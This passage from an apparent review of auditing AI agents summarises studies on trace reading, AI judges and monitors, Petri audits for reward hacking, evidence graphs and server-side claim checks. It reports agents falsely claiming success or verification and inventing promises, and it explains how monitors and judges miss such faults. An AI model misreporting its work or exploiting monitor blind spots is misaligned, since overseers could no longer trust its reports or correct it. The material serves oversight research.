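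Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be redrawn. Here there are two orders. A step accounts for 70 points if it is redrawn first and 21 if it is redrawn second (from 30% to 9%), for an average of 45.5. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for a third that played no part.

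The loan case could involve an interaction of this kind, since the postcode has a clear effect with the right credit report and possibly none with the wrong one. To find out, the auditor would have to run the missing combination, the wrong report with the other postcode. Four factors with two values each give 16 combinations, or 800 runs at 50 runs per combination, and each additional two-value factor doubles the total.

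## How well people and AI auditors use these records

Replay can take hundreds of runs, so most audits will depend on a person or an AI model reading the stored record. Unlike an ideal reader, a real one can do worse with more of the record, by missing the line that matters or believing the wrong part. In CTXGAP, an AI reader did well with the full context, but it had been given specific questions, which auditors often lack.

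### Seeing the reasoning makes people defer

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw only the recommendations, a second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third also saw a long version.

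| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when both had the same ratings | Agreed with the AI when the participant had one more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used what they knew, but those who saw reasoning deferred more to an AI that knew less than they did. The last column somewhat overstates the harm, because the reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when deferring was sensible, so they had less room to improve in the second.

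An auditor who knows something the agent didn't is in a similar position. But the effect was only about four percentage points, and the participants were making simple decisions outside their own profession, with no record of actions to compare with the reasoning. Experts might rely more on their own knowledge, or be more easily swayed by the jargon of their field.

### Missing errors in an action trace

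*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed a line in the trace that reported the agent had added three items to a food order, but the basket contained two. An auditor therefore needs to know which lines of a trace the agent wrote and which came from the outside system.

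The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a cited text summary, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, as the steps behind the refused loan would.

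The third study compared the normal display with a new one that linked a checklist to the trace. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The difference came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the normal display.

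Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one rated their confidence higher than before, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. That was also higher than the 4.2 from people who caught the error using the same display. One possible reason is that the checklist followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The study is small, but it gives little reason to treat an auditor's confidence as a sign of a thorough check.

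A better display helps people look things up. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered 93% of factual questions about an agent's runs correctly, up from 80% with an existing dashboard. As in CTXGAP, the questions told them what to look for. In everyday work, people may not check thoroughly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of doing a full review.

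### Checking each step in a spreadsheet

Reviewing each step as it happens might be easier than reading a long trace afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each significant change to show the formula, the affected cells and an explanation. The user can question or correct the step before continuing. Sixteen participants did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

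Participants met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. Participants and the tool together detected slightly more problems per session, 2.12 compared with 1.75. PISTA most clearly helped participants understand the agent's work. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it.

They also trusted PISTA more, and one participant said this made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions, not better review afterwards. Their experiment can't establish this, because the comparison group had only a plain summary and no good tool for reviewing finished work. An auditor who arrives months later can only review afterwards, though software could present a saved run one step at a time in much the same way.

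### What AI auditors gain from the full run

AI auditors can benefit greatly from seeing the full run if someone tells them what to check. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk in which a script handled each case correctly, then planted a single fault in copies of those runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A model with 14 billion parameters then judged 400 runs, including 100 without a planted fault.

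When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but the model flagged the clean originals of the same runs equally often, because the text it saw was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

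The model scored 0 on the hidden faults when it saw only the reply. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it scored 1, flagging all 200 hidden faults and none of the clean runs. An auditor who has only the loan rationale faces the same problem as a judge who sees only the reply, because the rationale would read the same if the debts really belonged to the applicant.

The model was much worse at checking the reply. When the fault was an invented promise to the customer, it flagged only 9 of 50 cases even with every step visible, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every clean run, so its alarms were useless. The planted faults were also simpler than many real ones, and the prompt listed the types to look for. The larger model raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still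 be 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only 55% of the alarms would be correct.

Other AI judges have failed despite having the information they needed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification did not help it detect agents' false claims of success. It scored 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Judges also tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, even when none of the actions had changed anything. A correct answer can also mislead them. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have verified every constraint, and many of the AI reviewers reported no error.

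The agent's own words can also influence the verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges changed their verdicts when the wording of the reasoning changed, even though the actions stayed the same. However, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a randomized test with 21 coding agents and 100 software issues, found that showing judges the agent's closing message along with its code did not make them wrongly accept more patches on average. An operator could similarly test its own AI auditor with and without the agent's rationale.

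A fuller record can't help an auditor who already has the evidence and doesn't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) offers a way to diagnose an AI monitor's mistakes by checking whether it selected the right files, received the relevant part of them, and judged them correctly. A fuller record can fix mistakes in selecting or receiving the evidence, but not in judging it.

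### Summaries that the log contradicts

An operator may want a cheap, fast model to check its agent's decisions. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, chooses from a list of options in about 0.2 seconds without writing any reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, gave it logs in which people joined and left projects and asked which projects one person currently belonged to. In some tests they added a one-line summary of the answer.

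Jev always answered correctly when given a correct summary. When the summary omitted the latest change and the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose that answer 61% to 100% of the time, even though the log contradicted it. Longer logs made this error more frequent. When errors came from the summary, Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so an operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a person would miss many of these errors.

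Qwen3.8-27B, a model that reasons in writing, did better, but its results depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked it to check summaries, it rejected 95% of the stale ones. When they asked only about the projects and left a stale summary in the prompt, it answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with at least 96% with no summary.

Agents' logs often contain summaries of this kind because compaction produces them. If the loan agent's history contains the line "credit checked, repayments 900", an AI auditor should check that line against the credit reports as a separate task before judging the refusal. The report detector described earlier treats work reports similarly.

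### What an AI auditor knows beforehand

Some AI auditors test a model in new situations instead of reading old records. In a tool called Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, the target model responds, and judges score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether background material helps such an auditor. They gave it a real codebase, transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, or nothing, and looked for three kinds of misbehaviour across four pairs of auditor and target.

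For reward hacking, the transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The codebase lowered the scores in two pairs, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, while those in the other two were already near the minimum. Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure.

The transcripts themselves may have contributed little to the increase. They came with the benchmark's abstract, and most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied only the abstract. The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a description of what to look for. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

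The score measures how much misbehaviour the auditor provoked. A higher score doesn't mean a more accurate audit, because nobody knows the true rate of misbehaviour in normal use. Two firms could test the same loan agent with Petri and report very different results because they briefed the auditor differently. Each report should therefore include the full briefing, and ideally the results under several other briefings.

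### Linking each claim to its evidence

Part of the difficulty comes from the form of the record. Jarmak argues that raw chronological text forces every reader, human or AI, to work out where the steps and decisions are before diagnosing anything. A possible middle course between a short report and a full transcript is to keep the transcript but link each claim in the report to the part that supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, do this by building a graph in four stages:

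1. Ordinary software copies the messages, tool calls and results into separate records, each with a link to the original transcript.
2. A model groups closely related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get their own entries.
3. The model groups these entries into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
4. The model adds labelled links. For example, a step "uses" a file, "produces" a table or is "checked by" a test, and a finding "supports" a claim.

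In the loan case, a reviewer could trace the claim that the ratio exceeds the limit back to the calculation and then to the first credit report. The reviewer would find no link from that report to an identity check, and the missing link would point to the error.

But the link could also be missing because of an error in the graph. Only the first stage is a direct copy. In the other stages, the model may group records wrongly or overlook a connection. Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to review, not a source of truth, and keep the original records one click away.

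Kim and colleagues tested LEDGER on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the first, the agent analysed air-quality data. The graph connected the reported daily pattern to the plot, the tables and the script, including a failed first run and its repair. In the second, the agent added a function for finding shortest paths to a Python library for analysing networks. After its first tests passed, it checked how the library's existing functions respond when a requested point isn't in the network, patched its own function to handle that case and added another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In these demonstrations, Kim and colleagues didn't count wrong or missing links, or test whether reviewers found more errors with the graph.

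Two user studies of similar tools give some idea of what to expect. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. Their tool picks out the relevant pages and reopens them as the agent saw them. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had the full list of steps in every case. They averaged 130 seconds to reach a correct judgment with the tool and 168 without it. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with the tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

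Selecting evidence risks leaving out relevant material. HANSEL instructs the model to leave out paths the agent abandoned, and in testing it missed about 14% of the relevant pages. A similar filter on the loan transcript might remove the second credit report, because the agent never used it.

In the other study, *PaperTrail* (2026), participants saw AI answers about research papers with claims linked to their supporting evidence. They trusted the AI less but didn't measurably change how much they relied on it.

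### Personal data and secrets in transcripts

All of these methods assume that someone is allowed to read the transcript of the run. But Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that a complete transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe" for reconstructing a decision.

Session records can expose private information. Panfilov and colleagues found 62 API keys (passwords that programs use), 33 ordinary passwords and 30 personal email addresses in the hidden reasoning of agent sessions that users had shared publicly, so removing secrets from the visible text is not enough. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examined 230,935 recorded sessions with a security agent. In 1,758 of them, users had pasted in details such as internal server names, and more than a hundred users had exposed keys to OpenAI's services.

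Agents add to the problem by retrieving or keeping more information than a task requires, which *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists as one of five main risks.

These findings support strict control over who can read a transcript more than they support deleting it, because the sensitive details are sometimes the evidence. An auditor who can't see the names and dates of birth on the two credit reports can't tell that the agent used the wrong one, unless another system compares them.

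### Checking claims on the server

Zhu and Wang's alternative is to have the operator's own server make such comparisons before the agent acts. The agent fills in a form stating which tool it wants to use, on what, with what effect and under which rule. The server treats the form as a set of unproven claims and checks them against its own records of the user's request, the policy and the proposed action. For amounts, the check is:

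amount in the action ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorized

A clear contradiction blocks the action. Uncertainty or missing information sends it to a person for review. The final decision is the strictest of the three made by the ordinary permission system, the claim check and any further controls on the action. A persuasive explanation therefore can't give the agent any permission it didn't already have.

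The stored audit record contains the result of each check, reason codes, short identifiers and hashes, but not the raw text. In the loan case, the form could name the credit report behind the refusal. If the lender's policy required the report to match the applicant's date of birth, the server would detect the mismatch and block the refusal before any letter went out, and no auditor would need to open the stranger's file.

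Zhu and Wang tested the method on 136 scenarios they had written themselves. It blocked all 96 that contained a clear contradiction, whereas a system that accepted any written justification let 60 of them through. This shows that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules cover what goes wrong in practice. When four AI models filled in the forms, their first attempts led to the expected outcome in 71 of 96 cases. None of the tests carried out a real action.

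Like an execution log, the server's records can't show why an agent acted, so they can't show whether the postcode affected the action. If the agent says it is unsure, the case goes to a person, but a declaration of certainty proves nothing. The guarantee also depends on the server's records being correct and on every action passing through the check.

The record also covers only the questions somebody anticipated. If the lender had not checked identity, the refused loan would have passed, and a later auditor could not have learned about the second credit report from the stored record. If the lender also kept the transcripts in a restricted store, an auditor could read a random sample to find what the short records missed.
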